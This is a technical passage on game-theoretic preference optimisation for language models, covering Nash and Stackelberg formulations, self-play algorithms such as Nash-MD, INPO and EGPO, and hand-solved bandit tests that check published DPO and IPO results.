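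The guarantee about win rates weakens in a way we can calculate. The equilibrium policy π\* has a payoff of at least 1/2 against any rival π′. Rearranging the payoff gives

P(π\*, π′) ≥ 1/2 − τ · KL(π′ ‖ πref).

With three options, a uniform πref and τ = 0.1, this ensures a win rate of at least 39%. The actual win rate can be much closer to 50%. In the 0.55 matrix, the equilibrium policy at τ = 0.1 wins 47.7% of the time against a rival that always plays c.

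For a language model, the bound can be too weak to guarantee anything. A rival that always gives the same response incurs a penalty of log(1/πref) for that response, so at τ = 0.01 the bound gives no protection against a response whose probability under πref is below e^−50. A hundred-token response with an average probability of 0.6 per token already falls below that threshold. So the penalised game mostly protects the policy from rivals that resemble πref.

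### Why self-play circles

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is to let the policy play against itself. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, describe one such algorithm, SPO (self-play preference optimisation), by Swamy and colleagues. SPO has no penalty. It starts from a uniform policy and repeats two steps:

1. Calculate each option's win rate against the current policy, (Pπ_t)(i).
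2. Multiply each option's probability by exp(η · (Pπ_t)(i)) and rescale, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. If a policy plays *a* too often, *c* has the highest win rate against it, so *c*'s share grows. Once *c* is common, *b* has the highest win rate, and then *a* again. The policy keeps moving, even though each update is a sensible response to the current policy.

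The updates actually push the policy outwards. Suppose the equilibrium π\* plays every option, as in a three-way cycle. Every option then ties with π\*, so π\* wins exactly half the time against π_t. One update changes the distance KL(π\* ‖ π_t) by

log Σ_i π_t(i) · exp(η · (Pπ_t)(i)) − η/2.

The policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so by Jensen's inequality the first term is at least η/2. The distance therefore never shrinks, and it grows unless all the win rates are equal. In the cycle where a beats b with probability 0.9, b beats c with 0.6 and c beats a with 0.7, the first step from a uniform policy raises the probability of a the most, although a has the lowest probability at equilibrium.

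The average of all the policies does converge. An option that kept winning against the past policies would have its probability multiplied up until it exceeded 1, which is impossible, so no option can win much more than half the time on average. With K options, T rounds and a suitable η, no option beats the average policy more than

1/2 + √(ln K / (2T))

of the time. For three options and 1,000 rounds, that is 52.3%. The limit is a true maximal lottery, because SPO has no penalty.

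Using the average policy means keeping every past model and picking one at random for each answer, which is impractical for large models. Averaging the networks' weights takes less memory but only approximates the average policy. Munos and colleagues use a moving average of weights as an opponent in one of their algorithms, Nash-EMA.

### Making the last policy converge

The penalty helps because it pulls the policy inwards at every step. The algorithms below add it to the self-play update:

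log π_{t+1}(i) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(i) + ητ · log πref(i) + η · (Pq_t)(i) + constant.

Here q_t is the opponent. If the policy and the opponent converge to the same π, this equation becomes the regularised fixed point. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) lists Nash-MD and EGPO among the algorithms that seek this equilibrium. They differ mainly in their choice of opponent.

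| Algorithm | Opponent q_t | Which policy converges |
|---|---|---|
| SPO (no penalty) | current policy | average, to a maximal lottery |
| INPO | current policy | average and last |
| Nash-MD | blend of current policy and πref | last |
| EGPO | a look-ahead policy | last |

#### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, first blends the current policy with πref by averaging their log-probabilities, with weights 1 − ητ and ητ. It then calculates each option's win rate against the blend and shifts the blend towards options with higher win rates.

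The proof shows that each step multiplies the remaining distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ and adds at most 2η². A constant η therefore leaves an error of up to 2η/τ. If η shrinks over time as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. These are worst-case figures, but they show why developers can't recover the exact guarantees simply by setting τ close to zero.

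For neural networks, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient. The model generates one response, and a blend of the model and πref generates the other. Training then raises the probability of the first response according to its win rate minus the penalty. The convergence theorem covers only the exact update on a table of options.

#### INPO

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the current policy as the opponent. Each step minimizes a squared loss like IPO's on pairs that the current policy generates, so INPO needs only a winner and a loser for each pair, not an estimated win rate for each response.

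*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO)* proves that the average policy's error falls like 1/√T and that the last policy's distance from the equilibrium falls like 1/T. Both results assume that the ratio π/πref stays within fixed bounds throughout training. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) points out that nobody has verified this assumption. Its comparison of methods lists last-policy convergence for INPO but not for online mirror descent, the general method on which INPO is based.

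For exact updates that start at πref, the assumption holds automatically. Each step averages the current log(π/πref) with the win rates divided by τ, which lie between 0 and 1/τ, so after rescaling, the log-ratio stays between −1/τ and 1/τ. The theorem then gives a bound of 32/(τ²(T + 1)), four times Nash-MD's. So the penalised self-play update converges in this setting. The disagreement is about neural networks, where each step is approximate and errors could push the log-ratio outside this range.

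#### EGPO

EGPO adds a look-ahead to each step:

1. From the current policy, take a trial step using win rates against the current policy.
2. Return to the current policy and take the real step using win rates against the trial policy.

In a cycle, the trial step shows where the policy is heading. The real step then responds to what would beat the policy there instead of what beats it now, which bends the policy's path inwards.

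Zhou and colleagues prove that with exact updates, the distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per step with no leftover error. Noisy estimates of the win rates add a constant error but don't slow the convergence. The theorem requires a learning rate η of at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1) for K options, so the guaranteed convergence is slower with more options. At τ = 0.1, cutting the distance bound by a factor of 1,000 takes about 490 steps with three options and about 138,000 with a thousand.

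The last policy can also provably approach the unregularised equilibrium. With a uniform πref and τ = ε/(4 ln K), enough exact steps give a policy that no rival beats more than 1/2 + ε/2 of the time. For three options and ε = 0.01, τ is about 0.0023 and no rival wins more than 50.5% of the time.

#### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues prove that the average gradient of online IPO equals the self-play gradient, so online IPO has the right fixed point, but this doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The gradient for each response also scales with its current probability, so training is slow to raise the probability of a response that the policy rarely produces. Zhou and colleagues avoid this slowdown by drawing the two compared responses uniformly and only the opponent's response from the current policy. For language models, uniform sampling would produce nonsense, so they approximate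 it by sampling at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random.

### Retraining a policy on its own samples

Developers often work in rounds, collecting comparisons of the current model's responses, training a new model and repeating. Chen and colleagues analyse a version in which IPO training reaches its optimum in every round. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. Each round's reference policy is a blend of the original πref and the current policy, with weight α on the latter.

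With λ = 1 and α = 0, each new policy is the best reply to the previous one. The only resting point is the regularised equilibrium, but a best reply can overshoot it. In a three-way cycle where each option beats the next with probability 1/2 + m, and both πref and the fixed source are uniform, an even split is the resting point. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy starting near it oscillates forever if

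α² + m²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, m is 1/6. With λ = 1 and α = 0, the policy oscillates when τ is below about 0.096. Drawing half of the samples from the fixed source lowers this threshold to 0.048, and setting α to 0.9 raises it to 0.22. If α = 1, so that each round's model becomes the next round's reference, the policy oscillates at every τ.

They also give a condition that ensures convergence from any starting point, for any matrix:

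α + (λ/(2τ)) · ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1,

where the norm measures how far the matrix is from one in which every pair ties. With λ = 1 and α = 0, this requires τ above 0.144 for the 2/3 cycle and above 0.23 for the 0.55 matrix. The second figure would rule out every τ at which the Condorcet winner leads. But the condition is cautious, because a direct stability calculation for the 0.55 matrix shows that at τ = 0.1 small deviations from the equilibrium roughly halve each round.

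A clear ranking causes a different problem, which Chen and colleagues call collapse. They assume strong stochastic transitivity and that each option does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. If α = 1, the policy approaches always playing the top option. If α is below 1, it gets closer to doing so as λ/(τ(1 − α)) grows.

Each round of retraining adds its preferences to the log-probabilities and keeps a fraction α of what earlier rounds added, so the total effect is 1 + α + α² + …, or 1/(1 − α) times that of one round. Once retraining settles, the policy behaves as if the regularisation strength were τ(1 − α). With τ = 1 and α = 0.9, the effective strength is 0.1, which puts c ahead in the 0.55 matrix even though τ looks far too large. Refreshing the reference model therefore lowers the effective strength while the stated τ stays the same.

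Collapse isn't always a failure, because when there is a clear best option, always playing it is also the maximal lottery. It is a failure if the developer wanted varied answers, or relied on πref to keep the policy away from responses the judges had assessed badly. Chen and colleagues find the same two patterns, oscillation and collapse, for DPO.

### Stackelberg learning and the case against random answers

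When preferences form a cycle, a model at equilibrium gives different answers to the same question. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that this is undesirable when users need consistent and reliable answers. They propose a game in which a Leader commits to a response and a Follower sees it before choosing its own. Choosing at random no longer helps the Leader, because the Follower can reply to the response the Leader actually played.

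Without penalties, the Leader should choose the option with the best worst-case win rate:

choose i to maximise min_j P_ij.

In the cycle with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the worst-case win rates are 0.3 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c, so the Leader always plays c and the Follower replies with b. Always playing c guarantees a win rate of only 40%, compared with 50% for the 1 : 2 : 4 maximal lottery.

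An option's worst pairwise result is also u(i) in Kim and colleagues' proportional rule, so the Leader makes the choice that their rule approaches at high sharpness. The Leader plays the Condorcet winner if there is one, but otherwise it can choose outside the Smith set. Suppose a, b and c form the 2/3 cycle, and a fourth option d loses to each of them 45 to 55. The worst result is 1/3 for each member of the cycle and 0.45 for d, so the Leader plays d even though each of the others beats it by majority.

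Pásztor and colleagues train both roles with gradient steps and give the Follower a larger learning rate. A single language model can play both roles, because it can act as the Follower when prompted to improve the previous answer. With positive penalties the game has a unique solution, but the convergence guarantee covers only the average of the policies, so Stackelberg learning doesn't yet remove the need to average.

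They also argue that the Follower helps an individual user who rejects the first answer. In the even three-way cycle, two independent draws from the lottery include a user's favourite answer 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. The Leader and Follower together include it 67% of the time after two answers and 100% after three. This advantage comes from never repeating an answer, so a lottery that excluded answers already shown would do equally well in this example.

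Three points weaken the objection to randomness. In the unregularised game, the lottery randomises only when no option beats all the others. Much of the randomness in a trained model comes from the KL penalty, which RLHF, DPO and IPO also use. A developer can also sample one answer for each user and question and store it, so that nobody gets contradictory answers on different days.

Munos and colleagues argue that mixing between options is a better match for a divided population. In their example, three types of judge have nearly equal numbers and their combined preferences form a cycle. If one type is a percentage point smaller than a third, the equilibrium plays the three options 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the time. Reward maximisation always plays one option, and switches to another if that type is slightly larger than a third instead. The equilibrium changes smoothly here because of the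 cycle. Without a cycle, it can jump between options as reward maximisation does.

Randomising seems reasonable for matters of taste. But when a question has a right answer, such as the dose of a medicine, a cycle in the judges' preferences is better evidence that they need more information than that the model should choose its answer at random.

The lottery and the Leader both use average preferences, which can't distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half find harmful. Horwitz and colleagues raise this problem and replace the average win rate with a risk measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If the risk is measured over the opponent's responses, this counts against an option like a in the 0.55 matrix, whose high average comes from one very weak opponent. Detecting harm to a minority of users requires measuring risk over groups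 of people, so the data must record who made each comparison.

### Several criteria at once

Bhatia and colleagues' method for comparisons made separately on each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, is hard to scale. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, propose a more tractable version called the maximum-entropy Blackwell winner. It is the policy that maximises

min over criteria k, min over rivals π′ of [P^k(π, π′) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ πref)],

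where P^k is the preference matrix for criterion k. The opponent chooses both the rival policy and the criterion that the judge will apply. Only the rival pays the penalty, so it can't win by playing responses that πref would almost never give.

With several criteria, self-play no longer works, because the order of moves matters. Suppose there are two options, a and b, and every judge prefers a on the first criterion and b on the second. Ignoring the penalty, a policy that must commit first does best by playing each option half the time, and its worst-case win rate is 25%. If the opponent committed first to a rival and a weighting of the criteria, the policy could copy the rival and win half the time on every criterion. With one criterion, the minimax theorem makes the two orders equivalent, and proofs about self-play rely on this.

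Zhang and colleagues avoid training a second model by solving the opponent's problem exactly. For a given criterion, the worst rival has probabilities proportional to πref(j) · exp(−P^k(π, j)/τ), where P^k(π, j) is the policy's win rate against option j. Substituting this rival leaves a concave function of the policy, so any local maximum is also a global one. Their algorithm, PROSPER, repeats the following steps for each prompt:

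1. Sample responses from the current policy and from πref.
2. Estimate the policy's score on each criterion against that criterion's worst rival, and select the criterion with the lowest score.
3. Estimate how often each sampled response would beat that rival on the selected criterion.
4. Use a squared loss to shift the policy towards the responses with higher win rates.

With one criterion, the target becomes an ordinary maximal lottery as τ shrinks to zero. A larger τ ties the rival to πref, so weak options influence the target again. In the 0.55 matrix with a uniform πref, "always a" scores higher than "always c", the Condorcet winner, whenever τ is above about 0.15, because a rival that stays close to πref still plays b often enough to favor a.

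## Bandit tests of DPO and IPO against computed optima

In a bandit with only three or four options, you can solve DPO and IPO by hand and check whether training reaches the predicted optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues published tests of this kind when they introduced IPO, and later papers still cite those tests as evidence that DPO overfits. The hand solutions confirm the best-known result but don't match two of the others as printed.

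The set-up has no prompts, and the policy is a softmax over one logit per option. Training minimises the DPO or IPO loss with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's step size, at a learning rate of 0.01. Each run lasts 18,000 steps, and each step uses nine labels drawn with replacement from a tiny dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues repeated each run with ten random seeds, plotted the average learning curves for several values of τ, and found very narrow 95% confidence intervals. The three-option runs reuse the same few labels for every seed, so their narrow intervals show that training is repeatable but don't measure how well the labels represent the judges.

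In the solutions below, πref is uniform and (a, b) stands for a label in which a beat b.

### Two options and a unanimous preference

The simplest case, where judges always prefer a to b and µ is uniform over the two, can be solved without training. DPO's optimum is to always play a, at every τ. IPO's closed-form optimum plays a with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is nearly even at τ = 10, with 51% on a.

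IPO learns the same policy from a dataset with the single label (a, b). IPO's sampled loss counts each label twice, once in each order. One term is smallest when the gap between the two log-ratios is 1/τ and the other when the gap is 0, so their sum is smallest halfway between, at 1/(2τ).

The DPO result describes a limit, and a large τ can greatly delay reaching it. After 18,000 steps of plain gradient descent on the one label, at a learning rate of 0.01, the policy's probability of choosing a is 99.7% at τ = 1 but only about 74% at τ = 10. Reaching 99% at τ = 10 would take more than 10^19 steps. DPO's gradient depends on τ times the gap, so at a large τ the loss is almost flat long before the policy is close to deterministic. Adam gets there sooner because it enlarges small gradients, but a DPO policy that looks well regularised at a large τ may still be undertrained.

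### Three labels that form a ranking

For the first trained example, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues collected one label for each pair of three options. They ran the case in which the labels form a ranking rather than a cycle:

D1 = {(a, b), (b, c), (a, c)}.

IPO wants the winner of every label to sit 1/(2τ) above the loser, measured by log(π/πref). It can't satisfy all three labels, because if a is 1/(2τ) above b and b is 1/(2τ) above c, then a is twice that far above c. Swapping a with c and reversing every label leaves D1 unchanged, so b must lie midway between them. Let x be the gap between neighbours. The loss is

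2 · (x − 1/(2τ))² + (2x − 1/(2τ))²,

and its minimum is at x = 1/(3τ). The odds of a, b and c are therefore exp(1/(3τ)) : 1 : exp(−1/(3τ)).

DPO has no such conflict, because its loss on each label keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows. Widening all three gaps therefore always lowers the loss, and the policy approaches "always a" at every τ.

| τ | IPO: a | b | c | DPO: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
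| 10 | 34.4% | 33.3% | 32.2% | tends to 100% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% | tends to 100% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% | tends to 100% |

The reported curves agree with this. DPO converged to the deterministic policy for every τ tested, and IPO did not converge to it when regularisation was strong.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their small experiments are "sufficient to prove that IPO is better suited to learn from sampled preferences". The D1 test does show that τ controls IPO's policy but not DPO's, which matters to a developer relying on the anchor. But IPO doesn't become more cautious when there is less data. Its optimum depends only on the share of labels that each option wins, so three unanimous labels produce the same policy as three thousand, and at τ = 0.1 IPO puts 96% of its probability on option a after two wins.

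The test also favors policies that stay close to πref, which isn't the same as choosing what the judges prefer. Suppose the true preferences form a clear ranking, in which a beats b and b beats c two thirds of the time and a beats c four fifths of the time, and a developer trains on one sampled label per pair. Averaged over all possible datasets, DPO plays the best option 59% of the time, while IPO plays it 58% of the time at τ = 0.1 and only 39% at τ = 1. DPO's overconfidence does no harm here because a uniform πref has no useful information to preserve. A language model's πref already gives nonsense almost no probability, so moving far from it can do much more harm, which a three-option bandit with a uniform πref can't measure.

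### Three labels that form a cycle

The other possible dataset is

D2 = {(a, b), (b, c), (c, a)}.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues defined the cyclic dataset but didn't run it. It can be solved by hand. The three gaps around the cycle must sum to zero. Both losses are convex and treat the three labels identically, so the best solution makes the gaps equal, and therefore all zero. IPO and DPO both return πref at every τ, so a plot would probably have shown little.

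So D2 can't distinguish the two methods, but repeating one of its labels would. If a beats b twice and the other two labels stay the same, both methods rank a first, c second and b last. At τ = 1, IPO plays a, c and b 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, and DPO plays them 48%, 31% and 21% of the time. DPO reacts more strongly to the extra label, but its policy doesn't collapse as it does on D1, because every option has lost at least once.

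### The dataset with an unobserved pair

The last three-option experiment concerns options that never win, which are common in small datasets. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the dataset as two labels,

D3 = {(a, b), (b, a)},

with the pair of a and c completely unobserved. They report that DPO ignores πref however strong the regularisation, whereas IPO lowers the probability of the unobserved option gradually as τ changes.

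Neither result follows from those two labels. Let h be the gap between a and b. The IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))² + (−h − 1/(2τ))² = 2h² + 1/(2τ²),

which is smallest at h = 0. The DPO loss, log(1 + exp(−τh)) + log(1 + exp(τh)), is also smallest at h = 0. A policy that starts from πref therefore starts at the minimum of both losses. Neither label mentions c, so c's logit never receives a gradient. Both methods should play each option a third of the time at every τ, and both sets of learning curves should be flat.

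Random batches don't explain the reported contrast. A batch of nine can't contain equal numbers of the two labels, so the odds between a and b will fluctuate a little during training. But even if those odds reached 2 to 1, the softmax would lower c's share only from 33.3% to 32.0% under either method.

#### What the other versions show

An earlier preprint by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) has the same two labels and describes the results the same way. Its last revision was in November 2023, so it contains no later correction.

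The versions write the IPO loss differently. The preprint uses a plain squared error, (h − 1/(2τ))², as do Calandriello and colleagues. The published paper multiplies this error by τ, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses a form equal to τ² times the error. The size of the first gradient is therefore 1/τ in the preprint's form, 1 in the published one and τ in the survey's. These factors don't move the minimum, and they can't create a gradient for an option that isn't in the data. They should also hardly affect the learning curves, since Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient.

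#### A reconstruction

What follows is a guess at the intended dataset, and nothing published confirms it. Suppose the printed set lost one label, and c had also been compared with b and lost:

D3 (reconstructed) = {(a, b), (b, a), (b, c)}.

The pair of a and c is still unobserved, and c now appears once and never wins, as the surrounding text describes.

Under IPO, the first two labels make a and b equally likely. Only the third label involves c, so IPO can satisfy it exactly by setting the log-probability of c 1/(2τ) below that of b. The probabilities of a, b and c are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : exp(−1/(2τ)). DPO also makes a and b equally likely, but its loss keeps falling as b becomes more likely relative to c, so its policy tends to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

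| τ | IPO: a and b, each | IPO: c | DPO: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.9% | 32.2% | tends to 0 |
| 1 | 38.4% | 23.3% | tends to 0 |
| 0.1 | 49.8% | 0.3% | tends to 0 |

This matches both reported results. Under IPO, c's probability falls gradually as τ shrinks, and under DPO it vanishes at any τ.

The obvious alternative is {(a, b), (b, c)}, which also leaves a and c uncompared. But a never loses in that dataset, so DPO would put all of its probability on a. That doesn't fit the remark by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that only a single probability is disturbed in their example, whereas the whole policy collapses on D1. The three-label version does fit it.

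If the reconstruction is right, the test supports a narrower claim than the heading "IPO Does not Exclude Actions" suggests, which is that IPO leaves a losing action with a meaningful probability only if the developer sets τ high enough. If b and c are equally good, c has an even chance of losing its only comparison. DPO permanently removes c after that one loss. IPO at τ = 1 keeps about 70% of c's original probability, which seems a proportionate response to one loss, but at τ = 0.1 it leaves c with a probability of a third of one per cent.

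#### The printed version is a different test

The two labels as printed are still a useful test of what happens to an option that the data never mention. The loss does not determine c's probability, as with any disconnected option, so that probability is a third after training only because it started there.

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, propose removing this freedom by adding an explicit penalty on KL(πref ‖ π). The developer generates samples from πref in advance, then trains the policy to keep giving them a high probability. Because the two policies are in the opposite order from the usual penalty, training never needs fresh samples from the current policy.

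In the three-option bandit, such a penalty keeps c, the option nobody compared, at exactly its reference probability for any positive weight, however small. The pairwise loss fixes the ratio of a's probability to b's but leaves their total free, and for any given ratio the penalty is smallest when that total is the same as under πref. On the single label (a, b) at τ = 0.1, IPO cuts c from 33% to about 8% without the penalty and leaves it at 33% with the penalty. Jiang and colleagues derive their method but report no experiments, so it is unclear how well this carries over to a network in which responses share parameters.

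### Four options and a disputed winner

The published paper has one experiment that the preprint lacks. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues chose a full preference matrix over four options to include a cycle and bring out the difference between the methods. The last column gives Borda scores against uniformly drawn opponents, with self-comparisons counted as half a win.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | Borda score |
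|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |

Option 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, while option 4 beats each of them three times out of four. Option 4 is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, so nearly every target proposed for a complete matrix selects it.

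Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that IPO moves back towards the uniform πref as τ grows, but DPO does not. They also report that at τ = 0.1, IPO picks option 4 and DPO picks option 1. They attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 entry skewing the result towards option 1.

#### The computed optima

IPO's policy follows directly from the Borda scores. For DPO, the Bradley-Terry rewards that best fit the matrix, with all pairs weighted equally, are about 1.37 for option 4, 0.52 for option 1, 0.26 for option 3 and 0 for option 2. As a check, each option's fitted win rates against its three rivals sum to 2.25, 1.49, 1.25 and 1.01, in the same order, and these totals match those in the matrix.

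| τ | Method | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | IPO | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.8% | 25.5% |
| 10 | DPO | 24.9% | 23.7% | 24.3% | 27.1% |
| 1 | IPO | 24.8% | 22.0% | 23.3% | 29.9% |
| 1 | DPO | 21.2% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 0.1 | IPO | 11.7% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 78.3% |
| 0.1 | DPO | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.98% |

The IPO rows agree with the published account, but the DPO rows contradict it in two ways. DPO's optimum plays option 4 almost every time at τ = 0.1. It also returns to πref as τ grows, because every entry of the matrix lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the rewards are finite. DPO stays further from πref than IPO at the same τ because its reward gaps are about 4.4 times as large. Over a limited range of τ, this larger distance might look like a failure to regularise, but it can't explain option 1 coming first.

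The 0.99 entry isn't extreme enough to do so either. Even if option 1 beat option 2 every time, option 1's Borda score would reach only 0.5. Halpern and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda score, so option 4 would still come first.

#### Possible causes

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues don't describe how they drew comparisons from this matrix, so uneven sampling is one possible explanation. If they drew the two options independently from some µ, with options 1, 3 and 4 equally common, option 1 would overtake option 4 only when option 2 made up more than 58% of the draws. But IPO ranks options by the same Borda scores, so it would also pick option 1, and no independent µ can make the two methods disagree about the best option.

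Other ways of choosing pairs can reproduce the reported choice of options. One such dataset would hold 2,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2, 2,000 of options 3 and 4, 48 of options 1 and 4, 20 of options 2 and 3, and none of the other two pairs, with every win rate matching the matrix. At τ = 0.1, DPO would play option 1 about 82% of the time, while IPO would play option 4 about 56% of the time and option 1 about 39%. When the evidence conflicts, DPO gives the 99% result much more weight relative to the 75% results than IPO does. Nobody would collect data in these proportions on purpose, so the example shows only that sampling could explain the reported result.

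Labels from a very small sample could also explain why DPO ignored τ. If option 1 never lost in the sample, DPO would tend towards always choosing option 1 at every τ. With one label for each of the six pairs, the chance of this is 6%. But IPO trained on the same six labels would favour option 1 too, so this explanation works only if the two methods were trained on different samples.

Unfinished training looks less likely. At the start, with pairs weighted equally, DPO's gradient raises option 4 and lowers the other three, with option 1 falling least. If options 1 and 4 ever had equal logits, the next step of plain gradient descent would again raise option 4 relative to option 1, so option 1 could never get ahead. This argument doesn't strictly cover Adam, which rescales each logit's step separately. At τ = 0.1 the optimum puts option 4's logit about 8.5 above option 1's. Adam can move a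 logit by roughly 0.01 per step at this learning rate, so the 18,000 steps of the earlier runs would be ample to reach that gap.

A misprint in the matrix can't explain the disagreement by itself, because DPO and IPO favour the same option on any matrix when all pairs have equal weight. A misprint combined with a different calculation could. The paper's closed form for DPO uses each option's average log-odds of winning as its reward. This isn't exact on a matrix with a cycle, but someone could still apply it. With the printed entries, the formula gives option 4 a reward of 0.82 and option 1 a reward of 0.60, so option 4 wins. Option 1 overtakes option 4 once the 0.99 entry exceeds 243/244, or about 0.996. An entry of 0.999 misprinted as 0.99 would therefore produce the reported choice, and it would also fit the explanation that the lopsided entry skewed DPO's preference. This misprint wouldn't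 explain a failure to return to πref at large τ.

The evidence doesn't single out any of these. Anyone with the original code could probably settle the question in minutes, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues state in the published paper's reproducibility checklist that they didn't provide it. No correction or independent rerun of the four-option test appears to have been published.

Later work mostly repeats the overfitting result. Calandriello and colleagues restate that DPO can converge to deterministic actions, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* cites the synthetic bandit to show that IPO avoids the problem. The algebra for the two-option case and for D1 establishes this result without any training run, so it doesn't depend on the doubtful experiments. No such algebra supports the claim that DPO prefers option 1 to a Condorcet winner that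 is also the Borda winner, and a developer shouldn't count that claim as evidence against DPO until someone reproduces it.

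## Bandit tests of game-based learners, and how to build such a test

In a bandit test, a game-based learner may never settle on a policy, because its opponent changes as it trains. Offline DPO and IPO can't fail in this way. The published tests focus more on whether training settles than on whether it settles on the right policy.

### Five learners on random matrices

Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO with four other learners on bandits with ten options: the penalised self-play update, online IPO, Nash-MD and a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD. They used a softmax of ten standard normal logits as the reference policy and drew each pair's win rate uniformly between 0 and 1. Each option beats all nine others with probability 1/2⁹, so only about 2% of the matrices have a Condorcet winner, and the rest contain cycles.

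They measured the duality gap, which is the best payoff any rival can get against the policy minus the worst payoff the policy can get against any rival, with both players paying the KL penalty. Because the game is symmetric, the gap simplifies to

2τ · KL(π ‖ best reply to π).

The gap is zero only at the regularised equilibrium, and you can calculate it without knowing the equilibrium. With no penalty, it is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against the policy exceeds 1/2, so a policy that loses to its best rival 70% of the time has a gap of 0.4.

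With exact updates, EGPO's gap fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. Its lead was largest at τ = 0.01, and at larger τ the penalised self-play update did about as well. Online IPO's gap did not fall exponentially, Nash-MD's levelled off above zero, and the policy-gradient version converged only when τ was large.

The Nash-MD result probably comes from its fixed blending coefficient. Nash-MD's opponent is a blend of the current policy and πref, and Zhou and colleagues fixed the coefficient at 0.125. If that is πref's weight, Nash-MD settles at the best reply to the equilibrium for τ/0.875, not at the equilibrium for τ. Take the cycle in which a beats b with probability 0.9, b beats c with 0.6 and c beats a with 0.7, with a uniform πref and τ = 0.1. The regularised equilibrium plays a, b and c 28.1%, 19.8% and 52.1% of the time, while Nash-MD settles at 28.7%, 18.2% and 53.1%. The error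 is small, but the gap stops shrinking at about 0.0004, which would be visible on plots that go down to 10⁻⁶. Lowering the learning rate wouldn't help. Munos and colleagues' guarantee for Nash-MD uses a blend that moves towards the current policy as the learning rate falls.

All five learners used the same learning rate η at each τ, which makes the comparison simple but not necessarily fair, since each may have a different best rate. The rates also differed a lot between settings:

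| τ | η | Steps for EGPO's guarantee to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | about 70 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | about 3,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | about 3.5 million |

The step counts are calculated from EGPO's guaranteed convergence factor of 1 − ητ per step. At τ = 0.1 the learning rate is about twice what the theorem allows for ten options, so the theorem does not cover EGPO's convergence there. At τ = 0.001 the guaranteed convergence is so slow that a difference between methods probably reflects their speed rather than where they would end up.

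Zhou and colleagues varied the win rates and the policy separately. They ran the learners with either exact win rates or estimates from 100 samples per update, and with either one logit per option or a small neural network over 100 options. If a learner works with exact win rates and one logit per option but fails when one of these changes, the experimenter can tell whether sampling noise or the network caused the failure.

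### Iterated IPO on matrices made from ratings

Chen and colleagues tested repeated rounds of IPO, in which the current policy supplies some of the comparisons and part of the next reference. They built their matrices from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair, they picked one of the five attributes at random and set the win rate to σ(difference in score on that attribute).

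This gave 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 with a cycle, and the rest were dropped. The cycles come from judging different pairs on different attributes, such as one on correctness and the next on verbosity, so they aren't evidence that raters had cyclic preferences. If each judge picked an attribute at random, each pair's entry would be an average over all five attributes, which would probably produce fewer cycles.

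They give one cyclic matrix in full. One printed entry is 269, which must be 0.269 because the opposite entry is 0.731.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.5 |

Options 1, 2 and 3 form an equal cycle, so the maximal lottery assigns each a probability of one third and option 4 a probability of zero. The transitive example is a Bradley-Terry matrix with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

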